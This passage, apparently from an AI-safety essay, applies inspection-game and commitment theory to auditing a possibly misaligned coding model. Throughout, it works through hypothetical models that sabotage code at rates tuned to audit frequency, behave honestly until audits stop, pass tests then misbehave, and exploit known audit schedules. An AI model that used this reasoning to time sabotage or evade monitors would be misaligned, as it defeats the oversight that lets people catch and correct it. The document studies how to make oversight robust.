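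The inspectors' behaviour explains much of this. Under the high punishment they kept inspecting at least 31% of the time in most rounds, and at that rate a thief loses 2.75 points per theft on average. Punishment deterred theft because the inspectors did not cut back as far as their own interest suggested. Their habit of inspecting had some of the effect that a commitment to inspect would have had. But the thieves did not follow their own interest exactly either, since a third or more of them kept stealing at a loss.

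Rauhut and Junker then simulated agents who learn only from their own experience. Agents who made no random errors matched the predicted rates on average, although their behaviour varied widely around those rates. The human results matched those of agents whose decisions were about half random. The paper's title therefore attributes deterrence to the limits of human reasoning.

The implications for AI oversight are unclear. A capable model may make fewer errors than the Leipzig subjects, which would bring its behaviour closer to what the paradox predicts. But the people who decide whether to audit may be as slow to cut back as the inspectors in the experiment were. If the model expected that, higher penalties would deter it. The effect of higher penalties would therefore depend on how the model expects its overseers to behave, and a laboratory game between strangers provides little evidence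 about that.

A more recent experiment, *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), casts doubt on another part of the mechanism. It put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. A second member chose the probability of detection, between 25% and 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. The first member saw the size of the fine but not the probability of detection.

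When a participant had chosen the fine, the enforcers chose more detection at higher fines, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. When a computer drew the fine at random, this relationship disappeared. The potential takers did not notice this pattern, and their average estimate of the detection probability changed by only −5 to +3 percentage points between the lowest and highest fine, depending on who set the fine. They still took less often when fines were higher.

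These enforcers spent points to protect a charity, so many of them probably cared about more than their earnings. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the inspection game, in which the inspector cares only about costs and losses. But it does suggest that an overseer who sees sabotage as a serious wrong may audit more than the equilibrium predicts. The flat beliefs also matter, because extra audits deter wrongdoing only if potential offenders expect them.

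The two sides also may not settle at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their solver and auditor models do not in general converge to the mixed equilibrium as they train. Similarly, the coding company might neglect audits for months, audit heavily after an incident, then ease off once the reports come back clean. An average audit rate of 25% over such a cycle would deter very little during the months of neglect.

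### How trust weakens the threat

A company would be unlikely to let a model write code if it knew the model was misaligned, so its prior probability of misalignment, π, is usually low. An aligned model never commits a violation. If a misaligned model would sabotage a given change with probability v, the change therefore contains a violation with probability πv. The company is indifferent between auditing the change and skipping the audit when πv = 1.25%.

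In equilibrium, a misaligned model therefore sabotages 25% of changes if π is 5%, and 62.5% if π is 2%. At π = 1.25%, it has to sabotage every change to keep the company indifferent between auditing and skipping the audit. Below 1.25%, an audit would not be worth 10 even if the company were certain that a misaligned model would sabotage the change. So the company never audits, and a misaligned model sabotages every change.

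| Prior (π) | Sabotage by a misaligned model | Audit rate | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 25% | 25% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1.25% | 25% | 12.5 | 2.5 |

For an overseer that commits to audits, deterrence is worth the cost once π exceeds 0.25%. Between 0.25% and 1.25%, the company would gain by committing to audits, but it carries out none if it is free to skip them. At π = 1%, it loses 10 per change without audits, compared with 2.5 if it commits to them. A company that has tested its model thoroughly and found nothing wrong could easily be in this range, and it would see skipping audits as sound cost control.

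More trust in the model can even increase the expected harm, because the company stops auditing. The expected harm per change is 10 at π = 5% and 12 at π = 1.2%, although the model is much less likely to be misaligned in the second case. The company's total loss still falls slightly, from 12.5 to 12, because it saves the cost of the audits.

*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) has a similar structure. Some taxpayers comply out of habit and others cheat when cheating pays, and the tax office chooses whom to audit after receiving their returns. The habitual compliers correspond to the aligned model. If there are enough of them, auditing stops being worthwhile and the others can cheat freely. But the coding company faces a single model, so each audit report can change the company's prior.

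### Four clean audits

Suppose π starts at 5%, and both sides play the equilibrium for each change as it comes, without looking ahead. An audit then catches a violation with probability πvd. Because πv is 1.25%, this is always 1%, or c/H. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new prior:

π′ = (π − 0.01) / 0.99

Each clean audit lowers the company's suspicion by about one percentage point, from 5% to 4.0%, 3.1%, 2.1% and then 1.1%. After four clean audits in a row, its suspicion is below 1.25% and it stops auditing.

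At an audit rate of 25%, it takes about sixteen changes to reach four audits. A company that receives a thousand changes a week would receive sixteen within the first hour or so of the first working day.

All four audits come back clean with 96% probability, and in nearly all of those cases the model is aligned and skipping audits does no harm. But a misaligned model has a 21% chance of passing all four. It sabotages more as the company's trust in it grows, because a more trusting company is only willing to keep auditing if the sabotage rate is higher. That rate rises from 25% of changes to 31%, 41% and 60%, and once the audits stop, the model sabotages every change. With the original 5% prior that the model is misaligned, about one deployment in a hundred ends with a misaligned model running unaudited.

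The calculation assumes that the company learns nothing from the changes it doesn't read. In practice, an outage or a leak would reveal some sabotage, and the company would start auditing again. That protection depends on how quickly the harm becomes visible, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

### A model that waits

A misaligned model that looked ahead would have little reason to risk sabotage during those first sixteen changes. At that audit rate, early sabotage gains it nothing on average, so it loses nothing by working honestly. Honest work also raises its chance of passing all four audits from 21% to 100%. After that nobody audits, and it gains 1 from every violation.

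A clean record should not reassure an overseer who expects this. If aligned and misaligned models both pass every audit, passing is no evidence of either, and π stays at 5%. Suppose instead that the company thinks half of misaligned models would wait and the other half would behave as in the calculation above. After four clean audits π is about 3.1%, and further clean audits can never bring it below about 2.6%, because the patient models never fail one. If the company thinks more than about 24% of misaligned models would wait, no number of clean audits can bring π down to 1.25%.

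Continued suspicion of the model isn't enough to restart the audits. Auditing a change is worthwhile only if the model may have sabotaged that change, and a patient model is still waiting to do so. A company that decides one change at a time would therefore skip the audit even though it still distrusted the model. Once the model expected this, it would have no reason to keep waiting.

So complete honesty until the audits stop can't be an equilibrium against such a company. The model still has to sabotage just often enough to keep the company indifferent between auditing and skipping, and the model's patience affects the audit rate instead. A patient model loses more by getting caught, because when it is withdrawn it also loses the unaudited period to come, so patience reduces audits in the same way as a heavier penalty. If passing an audit leaves the model with future opportunities worth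 V, the audit rate that makes it indifferent falls to g / (d(g + l + V)). With V = 95, this is 1.25%.

If the company also looks ahead, it counts all the later harm that catching the model today would prevent. Suppose a catch prevents one unaudited week of 1,000 violations, which would do 1,000,000 in harm. An audit is then worth 10 even if violations are about a thousand times rarer than before, and in equilibrium a misaligned model would commit them about that rarely. Each clean audit would lower π by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so getting from 5% to 1.25% would take nearly 3,900 clean audits instead of four. This figure is rough because the harm that a catch prevents would change over time, but a clean record is worth less the further ahead both sides look.

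### Which promises the overseer has to keep

Economists who assume that the principal can commit often do so because the best scheme would fail otherwise. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* is a clear example. A principal has to choose between a new policy and the status quo, and the people who know the relevant facts have their own preferences about the outcome. They can either vote or make a specific claim that carries more weight. The principal then pays to check every claim that would change the decision, and decides against anyone who has lied. Nobody lies, since lying would gain nothing, so every check confirms what the principal already believed.

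Checks that never find a lie are still worth paying for, since the claims are true only because of them. Without the checks, people on both sides would exaggerate, and the principal could no longer use their claims to make a good decision. But once they have spoken, the principal has the same reason to skip the checks as the coding company does. In related work, commitment turns out not to matter when people can prove their claims with evidence they hold themselves, but the paper warns that this result does not carry over to checks that the principal has to pay for.

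*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) separates a promise to inspect from a promise about what will happen with or without an inspection. The word "commitment" usually covers both. In the paper's model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm. The regulator does not know how clean the firm could be but can pay to find out. The firm can refuse a limit that is too strict by closing or moving away, and then neither side gains anything.

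A regulator that can commit to both its limits and its inspections does best to inspect some firms at random. It gives firms that told the truth a laxer limit than it would otherwise choose, which encourages honesty and so reduces the inspections needed. If the regulator can commit to only one of the two, random inspection no longer helps, and in its best equilibrium it always inspects after some reports and never after others. A regulator that has committed to the limits but not the inspections will randomise only when inspecting and skipping are equally good for it, so it could inspect every time at no loss.

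This result differs from that of the inspection game, where an overseer without commitment can only audit at random, because the order of events is different. In Ahmadzadeh's model, the firm first sends a report that costs it nothing, and the pollution limit is set afterwards. He contrasts this with Fahad Khalil's 1997 model of auditing without commitment, in which the agent has already taken an action it cannot undo when the principal decides whether to audit. The principal in Khalil's model has to audit at random to deter non-compliance. The coding model is much closer to Khalil's agent, because it has already written its change when the change reaches the queue.

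A promise about outcomes can still make inspections believable, through what Ahmadzadeh calls self-punishment. The regulator announces in advance that if a report calls for an inspection and none takes place, it will set a limit so strict that the firm is sure to refuse it. Skipping the inspection would then leave the regulator with nothing, so it inspects. The coding company's equivalent would be a rule that a change drawn for audit cannot go into the product without an audit report. If an honest change is worth 50 to the company and an audit costs 10, skipping the audit saves 10 but loses the 50. The company therefore no longer gains by leaving a selected change unread, though it still has to keep to the rule and draw the changes fairly.

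His results also rely on inspections that always reveal the truth. He contrasts them with a 1989 model by Jeffrey Banks, in which inspections sometimes reveal nothing. As a result, agents who ought to avoid an inspection risk one, everyone sends the same message, and the principal learns nothing from it. AI reviewers also miss violations, so an overseer should not rely on an AI model's own account of a change to decide whether to audit it.

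The promise to inspect is generally the weaker of the two. Ahmadzadeh illustrates this with the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007. Accredited auditors verified each installation's emissions, as the law required. But governments, under pressure from industry, handed out far too many free allowances, and the price of carbon fell to almost nothing. An AI overseer could fail in the same way by carrying out every audit but continuing to use a profitable model after an audit finds sabotage. If the coding model expects the company to withdraw it after only half of such findings, its expected loss from being caught falls from 4 to 2. The deterrence threshold then rises from 25% to about 42%, so faithfully auditing a quarter of the changes no longer deters the model.

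## When no commitment is needed

An overseer needs commitment only if it would prefer to skip the audit when the time comes. In some situations it would audit anyway, and a model that worked this out would have no reason to doubt the policy. It is worth checking for these situations before setting up any arrangement that binds the overseer.

### Pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose the coding company has time to audit only one of two changes and knows that the model will sabotage one of them. Undetected sabotage would do 1,000 in harm in the login system and 500 in the billing system, and the model gains exactly what the company loses. An audit catches sabotage 80% of the time, and sabotage that is caught does no harm. The company does best to audit the login change with probability 3/4 and the billing change with probability 1/4. The expected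 harm is then 400 whichever change the model sabotages. Under any other split, the model could do more harm by sabotaging the change that is audited too rarely.

Announcing or leaking these odds would neither help nor hurt the company, as long as the draw itself stays secret. The company also has no reason to depart from them, because in equilibrium the model sabotages the login change a third of the time, and an audit of either change then prevents the same expected harm, about 267.

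Commitment is unnecessary in zero-sum games because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. In such a game, the best result a player can guarantee itself when the opponent knows its odds equals the lowest result the opponent can hold it to. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that the best random strategy to commit to is therefore also a Nash equilibrium strategy. He contrasts this with a small non-zero-sum game in which a player earns 1 without commitment and almost 2.5 by committing to a mixture that it would abandon if it could.

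The coding game is not zero-sum, because both sides prefer honest code that nobody audits to sabotage that an audit catches. Deterrence depends on this shared preference, which a model that cared only about hurting the company would not have. Such a model would gain 10 when the company audited an honest change and 210 when it audited a sabotaged one, so it would sabotage every change. A company that knew this would audit every change and lose 210 on each, with or without commitment. In this game, then, commitment is unnecessary under pure conflict only because deterrence is impossible. When both sides want to avoid some outcome, the minimax theorem does not determine whether commitment would help.

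### Audit capacity that is already paid for

Security games let the two sides' interests differ in a more realistic way. A defender spreads a fixed number of patrols over several targets, and an attacker picks one target. The defender always wants a patrol at the attacked target and the attacker always wants to avoid one, but they may disagree about which targets matter most. Los Angeles International Airport has used a system based on such games to place police checkpoints and dog patrols.

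Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender's best strategy to commit to is often also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker cannot observe it. They replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum, and show that the defender's equilibrium strategies stay the same. In both games, these are the strategies that minimize the attacker's best available payoff.

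The proof requires that a patrol able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. Air marshals don't meet this condition because they have to fly complete tours. The exception seems minor, since it made the two strategies differ in less than 6% of random games with a single attack.

Allowing several attacks at once weakens the result more. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker can hit two of three targets. If the attacker hits the most sensitive target, the defender loses 11 without a patrol there and 10 with one. For each of the other two targets, the loss is 3 without a patrol and nothing with one. A defender who can commit guards the sensitive target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to steer the attacker to the other two. Without commitment, the attacker always hits the sensitive target and the defender never guards it, because a patrol there would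 reduce the loss by only 1.

A coding model can sabotage many changes in a week, so the company could face the same problem. Suppose the company audits changes after merging them, and one change could leak the customer database. The threat of an audit might prevent the leak, but an audit after the leak would save very little, so a company that hadn't committed to auditing would spend its reviewers' time elsewhere.

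The patrols in these games also cost nothing extra to use. The coding company would be in the same position if it had already paid for 260 audits a week, perhaps through a fixed contract, by reviewers who have nothing else to do. Skipping an audit would then save nothing, so c is effectively zero. Auditing at the deterrence threshold with no violations becomes an equilibrium, because the company no longer gains by stopping when reports are clean. If the model did commit violations, the company would strictly prefer to use all 260 audits, which is just enough to deter the model.

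This argument fails if the reviewers have other useful work to do. If each audit takes them away from work worth 2, then c is 2, even though the company has already paid their wages. The violation rate is then 0.25%, and the company loses 2.5 per change on top of the wages. That is better than 12.5, but the loss would be zero if the reviewers had no other useful work.

### Audits that pay for themselves

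An audit that finds no sabotage may still find an ordinary bug. It can also supply an example for training, or improve the estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Let b now stand for the average value of such benefits to the company per audit. The net cost of an audit falls from c to c − b, so the equilibrium violation rate without commitment becomes

q = (c − b) / (dH)

and the company's loss per change becomes (c − b)/d.

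Suppose 2% of honest changes contain a bug that would cost 500 to repair after release, and reviewers find 80% of these bugs. Then b is 8 and the net cost of an audit is 2. The violation rate falls from 1.25% to 0.25%, and the company's loss falls from 12.5 to 2.5 per change. The company also keeps auditing for longer as its trust in the model grows. If it considers one change at a time and starts with a prior of 5%, it stops after 25 clean audits in a row instead of four. If b reaches 10, an audit is worth its cost even to a company that is certain its model is aligned, so deterrence has no net cost.

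Ordinary bugs are an unreliable basis for deterrence, though, because they become rarer as models improve. If only 0.5% of changes contained such a bug, b would fall to 2 and the equilibrium rate of sabotage would quadruple to 1%.

The benefit also has to come from the *random* audits. A company looking for bugs would review the longest and most complicated changes, and a model that noticed this could put its sabotage in short ones. Estimating the rate of misbehaviour does require a random sample, but each further audit improves the estimate less. After a week of 250 clean audits, another 250 would lower the company's 95% upper bound on the violation rate only from about 1.5% to 0.75%. If the company finds it worthwhile to do only 50 audits a week for this purpose, it will audit 5% of changes, which is far below the threshold.

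The relevant value is therefore that of the 250th audit of the week, which may be much lower than the average. A designer can ask whether the company would pay for 250 random audits a week of a model it fully trusted. If it would, the untrusted model has good reason to expect them.

### Cheap audits by a trusted model

The company can lower the cost of an audit instead of raising its benefit. Suppose the trusted model that finds 30% of violations could read a change at a cost of 0.1. The deterrence threshold rises to 67%, but without commitment the company's loss, c/d, falls from 12.5 to about 0.33 per change. Switching reviewers therefore helps this company more than keeping human reviewers and committing to an audit rate, which would leave a loss of 2.5.

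The comparison depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Suppose a person reads every change that the trusted model flags, at a cost of 10 each, and recognises 80% of the violations among them. The combined detection rate is then 0.24. Each audit costs about 0.2 on average if the trusted model wrongly flags 1% of honest changes, and about 0.6 if it wrongly flags 5%.

| Reviewer | Cost per audit | Detection rate | Threshold (p*) | Violation rate without commitment | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
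|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 0.8 | 25% | 1.25% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Trusted model alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.03% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Trusted model, then person (1% false alarms) | 0.2 | 0.24 | 83% | 0.08% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Trusted model, then person (5% false alarms) | 0.6 | 0.24 | 83% | 0.25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a trusted-model reviewer without commitment is no better than a human reviewer with commitment. The company should therefore include the human time spent on each flag in the cost of a trusted-model audit.

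A company that is free to skip audits also keeps auditing at higher levels of trust when audits are cheaper. It stops once π falls below 1.25% if it uses human reviewers, but only below about 0.03% if it uses the trusted model alone.

At the highest possible audit rate, the trusted model alone reads every change. This costs 0.1 per change, compared with 0.067 at the threshold rate, and gives the untrusted model an expected payoff of −0.5 from a violation. The company could still save 100 a week by switching the trusted model off, but a very small side benefit from the audits removes that incentive. If one honest change in a thousand contains a bug that would cost 500, and the trusted model finds 30% of these bugs, each audit saves 0.15 on average and costs 0.1.

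OpenAI stated in 2026 that it aims to monitor all of its tool-using workloads, which would be full coverage for that kind of work. Full coverage removes the random draw, so a missing audit can no longer be mistaken for an output that the draw didn't select. But it does not raise d, so it still cannot deter the untrusted model if d is below the floor of 0.2.

### Evidence that the model supplies

An overseer does not need to commit to audits if the model can prove that its work is sound and the proof takes no effort to check, because there is then no audit to skip. For some changes, the coding model might attach a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, which a small program could check with very little computation. Economists study such situations as evidence games. Osun and Ozbay, in *Evidence Games*, give the example of a person who has evidence about the quality of her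 own work and another person who sets her pay. She can show all, some or none of her evidence, but she cannot fabricate evidence.

In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) prove that commitment is unnecessary in a broad class of these problems. In one example, a dean has a single post to give to a department. Every department wants it, and some can prove how good their candidate is. Without making any promises, the dean looks at the evidence, forms a view of the departments that showed none, and gives the post to whichever department seems best.

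A promise could help only if it made the silent departments reveal more. Some of them have better candidates than the dean assumes, but they would already have shown proof if they had it, and a promise can't give them any. Others have worse candidates and may be hiding the proof. The only reward the dean could offer them for revealing it is a better chance of getting the post, but the dean wants the proof in order to reduce that chance.

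By the same logic, the coding company wouldn't need to promise to refuse changes that arrive without a proof. If honest work nearly always comes with a proof, a missing one suggests the work may not be honest, and refusing the change is the sensible response.

This reasoning fails if the model can choose how revealing the evidence is. *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games* (Gao and Luo, 2023) illustrates this with a used car. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one. If sellers know the quality and can prove it, those with good cars do, and the buyer infers that the rest are bad. But suppose the seller does not know the quality and chooses how strict an inspection to order. If 30% of cars are good, the seller's best inspection passes all of them and an equal number of bad ones. The buyer then breaks even on the cars that pass and gains nothing overall. A buyer who could commit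 to buying only when certain that the car is good would force the seller to order a fully revealing inspection, and would gain 0.3 on average. A coding model that writes the tests for its own changes is like this seller, so the company should choose the tests itself.

Checking costs undermine the result in a different way. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that some problems with costly checks have the same solution as a suitable evidence game, but caution that the principal may still need commitment when checks are costly. Suppose the dean has to pay to verify claims, and a department gets the post 60% of the time if it makes the strongest claim and 10% of the time if it makes the weakest. To remove the gain from lying, the dean has to check the strongest claim half the time. Everyone then tells the truth, so the dean could save money by skipping every check. In the evidence game, by contrast,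 the dean only has to make the best decision given what the departments have shown.

The company can tell whether it needs commitment by estimating how much work it takes to verify the evidence. A proof that a program can check in a second removes the need for commitment. A long written argument from the model, which a person has to read and verify, is another output to audit. Even a valid proof shows only that the specification is met, so it cannot rule out sabotage that the specification doesn't cover.

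### Tests that look like real work

An overseer may also be willing to check a model because the result will help it decide whether to use the model. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who can test an AI model on simulated tasks before deploying it but cannot punish it. In deployment, a misaligned model gains R if it misbehaves and loses 1 if it behaves well. The principal gains G if the deployed model behaves well and loses 1 if it misbehaves. If the principal does not deploy the model, both get nothing.

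A misaligned model that could recognise the tests would pass them all and misbehave afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore let the principal impose *imperfect recall*, meaning the model cannot remember earlier episodes or tell whether the current one is a test. The principal could do this by running a fresh copy of the model in each episode and making the tests look the same as real tasks. The model then has to behave well with the same probability, γ, in every episode.

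Suppose the principal deploys the model only if it passes all N tests. A misaligned model that always behaves well gets deployed but never does what it wants, and one that always misbehaves never gets deployed. Its expected payoff is γᴺ(R − (R + 1)γ), which is highest at

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 1, the model behaves well 25% of the time if there is one test, 37.5% if there are three and about 45% if there are ten. But more tests also give it more chances to fail, so its probability of passing every test falls from 25% to about 5% and then to about 0.04%.

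If G is also 1, the principal needs no commitment to follow this policy. Any failure proves the model is misaligned, and deploying it would lose money on average. A clean record makes the model very likely to be aligned, so deploying it is worthwhile. If π is 50%, three clean tests lower it to about 5%. With enough tests, the principal does almost as well as if it could see which models were aligned.

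Here the tests keep catching misaligned models, so the principal learns something it can act on. Random audits of a fully deterred model don't provide this information, because they only produce clean reports.

Without imperfect recall, the principal could still create uncertainty by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose it draws a number from 0 to 99 and deploys the model after that many clean tests. With R = 1, a misaligned model does best to misbehave immediately, which succeeds only if the draw was zero. The principal then catches 99% of misaligned models, but only if it would actually deploy a model untested whenever it drew a zero. A principal with serious doubts about the model would prefer not to deploy it untested.

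Chen and colleagues prove that this problem affects every such scheme with a limited number of tests. A model that remembers its history can detect when it has reached the last possible episode, which must be real, and a misaligned model misbehaves there. The principal expects this. A clean record up to that point cannot make the model look safer than it did at the start, so without commitment the principal can do no better with the tests than by deciding on the basis of π alone.

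Commitment has some benefits that imperfect recall does not provide. Suppose G is 2, so that the principal would profit from deploying even a misaligned model that behaved well half the time. With R = 1 and π = 50%, a principal who can commit can threaten not to deploy and so get a misaligned model to behave well nearly half the time, for a payoff of nearly 1.25. Without commitment, the principal can get at most 1. If it expected to profit from a model it knew to be misaligned, it would deploy that model whatever the tests found, and the model would then have no reason to behave well.

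The tests also have to be hard to tell apart from real work, but the resemblance need not be perfect. Chen and colleagues show that a principal who *can* commit still screens out misaligned models even if the models get clues about whether a task is real, provided that every clue also appears in tests with some minimum probability. They assume that the principal can judge every test result correctly, which is easier for a proof than for a long business plan.

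Their tests also use no resources, which matters for an overseer that already trusts its model. Suppose π is 1% and G and R are both 1. Deploying the model without tests has an expected payoff of 0.98, and perfect screening would raise this to 0.99. The whole set of tests therefore adds at most 0.01 to the expected payoff, a hundredth of the harm from a bad deployment. If running the tests would lower the payoff by more than this, the overseer would skip them, so it should compare that loss with π times the harm that they could prevent.

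## Whether to announce the audit rate

If an overseer has no other reason to carry out audits, it has to bind itself to an audit rate. But this won't deter the model if it thinks the policy is a bluff. The model decides whether to attempt a violation based on the rate it expects, although the actual rate determines how likely an audit is to catch it.

### Being bound and being believed

Suppose the coding company announces that it audits 26% of changes, just above the deterrence threshold, and has a 5% prior that the model is misaligned. The company might not have committed itself to that rate, and the model might not believe the announcement.

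| | Actual audit rate | What a misaligned model does | Company's loss per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound and believed | 26% | Writes honest code | 2.6 |
| Bound, not believed | 26% | Sabotages every change until an audit catches it | 42.2 |
| Believed, not bound | 0% | Writes honest code while the belief lasts | 0, then 50 |
| Neither | 25% | Sabotages a quarter of changes | 12.5 |

The last row is the inspection game again, in which the model knows that the company audits only when an audit is worth its cost.

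When the company is bound to its announced audit rate but the model doesn't believe this, audits catch sabotage instead of deterring it. The loss of 42.2 does not last long, because at this rate only about four violations get through on average before the company catches the model. Many companies could tolerate that, but a model that needs only one success will probably get it, and the announcement was meant to stop it from trying.

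A successful bluff is the cheapest of the four. By skipping every audit, the company saves 2.6 per change, or about 135,000 a year. But once a misaligned model discovers that nobody is reading its work, it can wipe out the year's saving with 135 sabotaged changes, which take it less than a working day to write. Even after allowing for the 95% chance that the model is aligned, the saving covers the expected losses from less than three weeks of exposure. The company would also have no audits to reveal that the bluff had failed.

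Belief comes in degrees, too. Let κ be the probability that the model assigns to the company keeping its word, and suppose it expects no audits otherwise. On average it expects a rate of κp, so the announced rate deters it only if

p ≥ p*/κ

At κ = 0.5 the company has to audit half of all changes, and below κ = 0.25 no announced rate is high enough. A promise to audit half the changes may also be harder to believe, because it costs more to keep.

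Doubts of this kind do even more damage when the model is considering a long plan. Suppose a model gains 1 from a ten-step plan if every step goes unnoticed and loses 4 if an audit finds any of them. If the model is certain that the audit rate is 10%, it expects to lose about 1.8 by trying. Now suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the company audits nothing and a 10% chance that the company audits everything. The expected audit rate is still 10%, but the model expects to gain 0.5 because it thinks it will probably face no audits. A strong suspicion that the whole policy is fake is therefore more dangerous than a low estimate of the rate.

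### When the model sees the commitment imperfectly

Stackelberg models usually assume that the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) considered this assumption separately from the leader's ability to move first. He found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

A simplified coding game illustrates the problem. The company knows that the model is misaligned. At the start of each week, it decides irrevocably whether to audit every change that week or none. The model receives a signal of this decision, then either works honestly all week or sabotages everything. If the signal is always accurate, the company audits, the model works honestly, and the company loses 10 per change.

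Now suppose that the glimpse is wrong one week in a hundred and that neither side randomises, so each can predict the other. A model that is sure the company audits will dismiss a glimpse of no audits as an error and work honestly anyway. But then the company can skip the audits and save 10 per change, so the model can't be sure that it audits. The company still can't reverse its decision, but moving first is no longer an advantage because the model has no reason to change its mind based on what it sees.

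*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's conclusion depends on restricting players to pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. His game always has a mixed equilibrium as well, which is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the simplified coding game, the company audits in about 97% of weeks in this equilibrium. When the model glimpses no audits, the glimpse is correct three times in four, which leaves the model indifferent about sabotaging, and it does so about 1% of the time. That small risk is enough to stop the company from skipping audits more often. The company loses barely more than 10 per change, and only about 10.2 even if the glimpse is wrong one week in ten, compared with 12.5 if the model sees nothing.

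Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a similarly reassuring result for games with more players. Apart from special cases, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation still approximately holds when observation is slightly noisy.

It is less clear that players would find the favourable equilibrium. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, tested Bagwell's example under many learning and evolutionary processes, and almost all of them allowed the outcome in which moving first brings no advantage. However, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game, with signals of differing quality, that found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. The simplified coding game has only the mixed equilibrium, so the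 two sides cannot settle into a worse one, although they might never settle at all.

Commitment can lose its value when observing it takes effort, just as it can when observation is noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games, if the follower has to spend even a little effort or money to observe the leader, both sides end up with the payoffs they would get if the follower could see nothing. If a model is confident that the company will audit, it has no reason to spend effort checking, and if the company knows the model isn't checking, it has no reason to audit. This result also has exceptions. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) analyses contests in which the second mover decides how precise a signal to buy, and finds one mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

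How far this applies to an announced audit rate depends on how the model treats the announcement. Some models might believe the rate they observe. If such a model could misread the rate by up to three percentage points, the company would deter it by auditing slightly more than 28% of changes, for an extra 0.3 per change. Bagwell's problem arises when the model already has a fixed belief about what the company is doing. If it is certain that the company has committed to 26%, it will attribute a small shortfall to noise, so the company can commit to a slightly lower rate. If it is certain that the company skips audits, no announcement will change that belief. Stating the rate in the model's instructions makes the number easy to read, but to verify it the model needs evidence strong enough to overturn its expectations, such as proof that the company followed the policy.

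The model may also be able to see only part of the policy. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies security games in which the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's actions. The usual assumption in such games is that the attacker has watched the defender long enough to learn its odds. The coding model might know how many reviewers the company has hired without knowing how carefully they read. The company could then keep to its announced 26% audit rate but have the reviewers read less carefully. If the detection rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double to 50%, and the announced rate would be accurate but too low to deter the model.

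### Publishing the rate without revealing the draw

Announcing that the company audits a quarter of changes is safer than announcing which quarter. If the model knew the selection before it wrote the code, the threat of an audit would apply only to the 250 selected changes, and a misaligned model could do 750,000 in harm each week with the rest. The simplest protection is to select the changes after the model has submitted its work, so that the selection can't leak beforehand.

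American air-pollution monitoring is an example of a regulator publishing the dates of its checks as well as their frequency. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar of measuring days before the year begins. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to track air quality around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013, including on days without ground measurements.

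Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, and those five days did not differ significantly from one another. The gap exceeded 7% in counties whose fine-particle level the previous month was above the annual standard, and disappeared in counties whose level was far below it. When a monitor was retired, the gap around it closed, mainly because pollution rose on the former monitoring days, so someone had been holding emissions down on those days. Zou suspects that local governments helped, since they face penalties if their county breaches the standard. They were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy.

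Polluters could do this because they knew which days the EPA would monitor. If the EPA had drawn the days at random and kept them secret, knowing the one-in-six rate would not have helped polluters time their emissions. Zou considers a random schedule but sees practical obstacles. The filters need fieldwork and laboratory analysis, so staff need notice, and a schedule drawn up at the start of the year might reach polluters through their local governments. An AI overseer has a much easier task because it can draw at random from work the model has already submitted, without notifying anyone in advance.

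The small average gap is not reassuring, though, because a coding model could switch between honest work and sabotage from one change to the next with almost no difficulty. Coal plants, by contrast, often run around the clock and cannot cheaply cut output for a day. Large gaps were more common in places with many manufacturers of wood products, which run at roughly 60% of capacity and can shift production around.

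Zou also found that sites measuring one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, and suggested that doubling the frequency might greatly reduce the gaming. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) casts doubt on this. It used a different set of pollution estimates for 2014 to 2020 and found a gap of about 9% at one-in-three sites. Its analysis of one-in-six sites was inconclusive. It also found a gap of about 4% at sites that are supposed to measure every day. The published calendar can't explain that gap, because those sites have no scheduled days off. Local agencies might be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, although the inspectors stress that their results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

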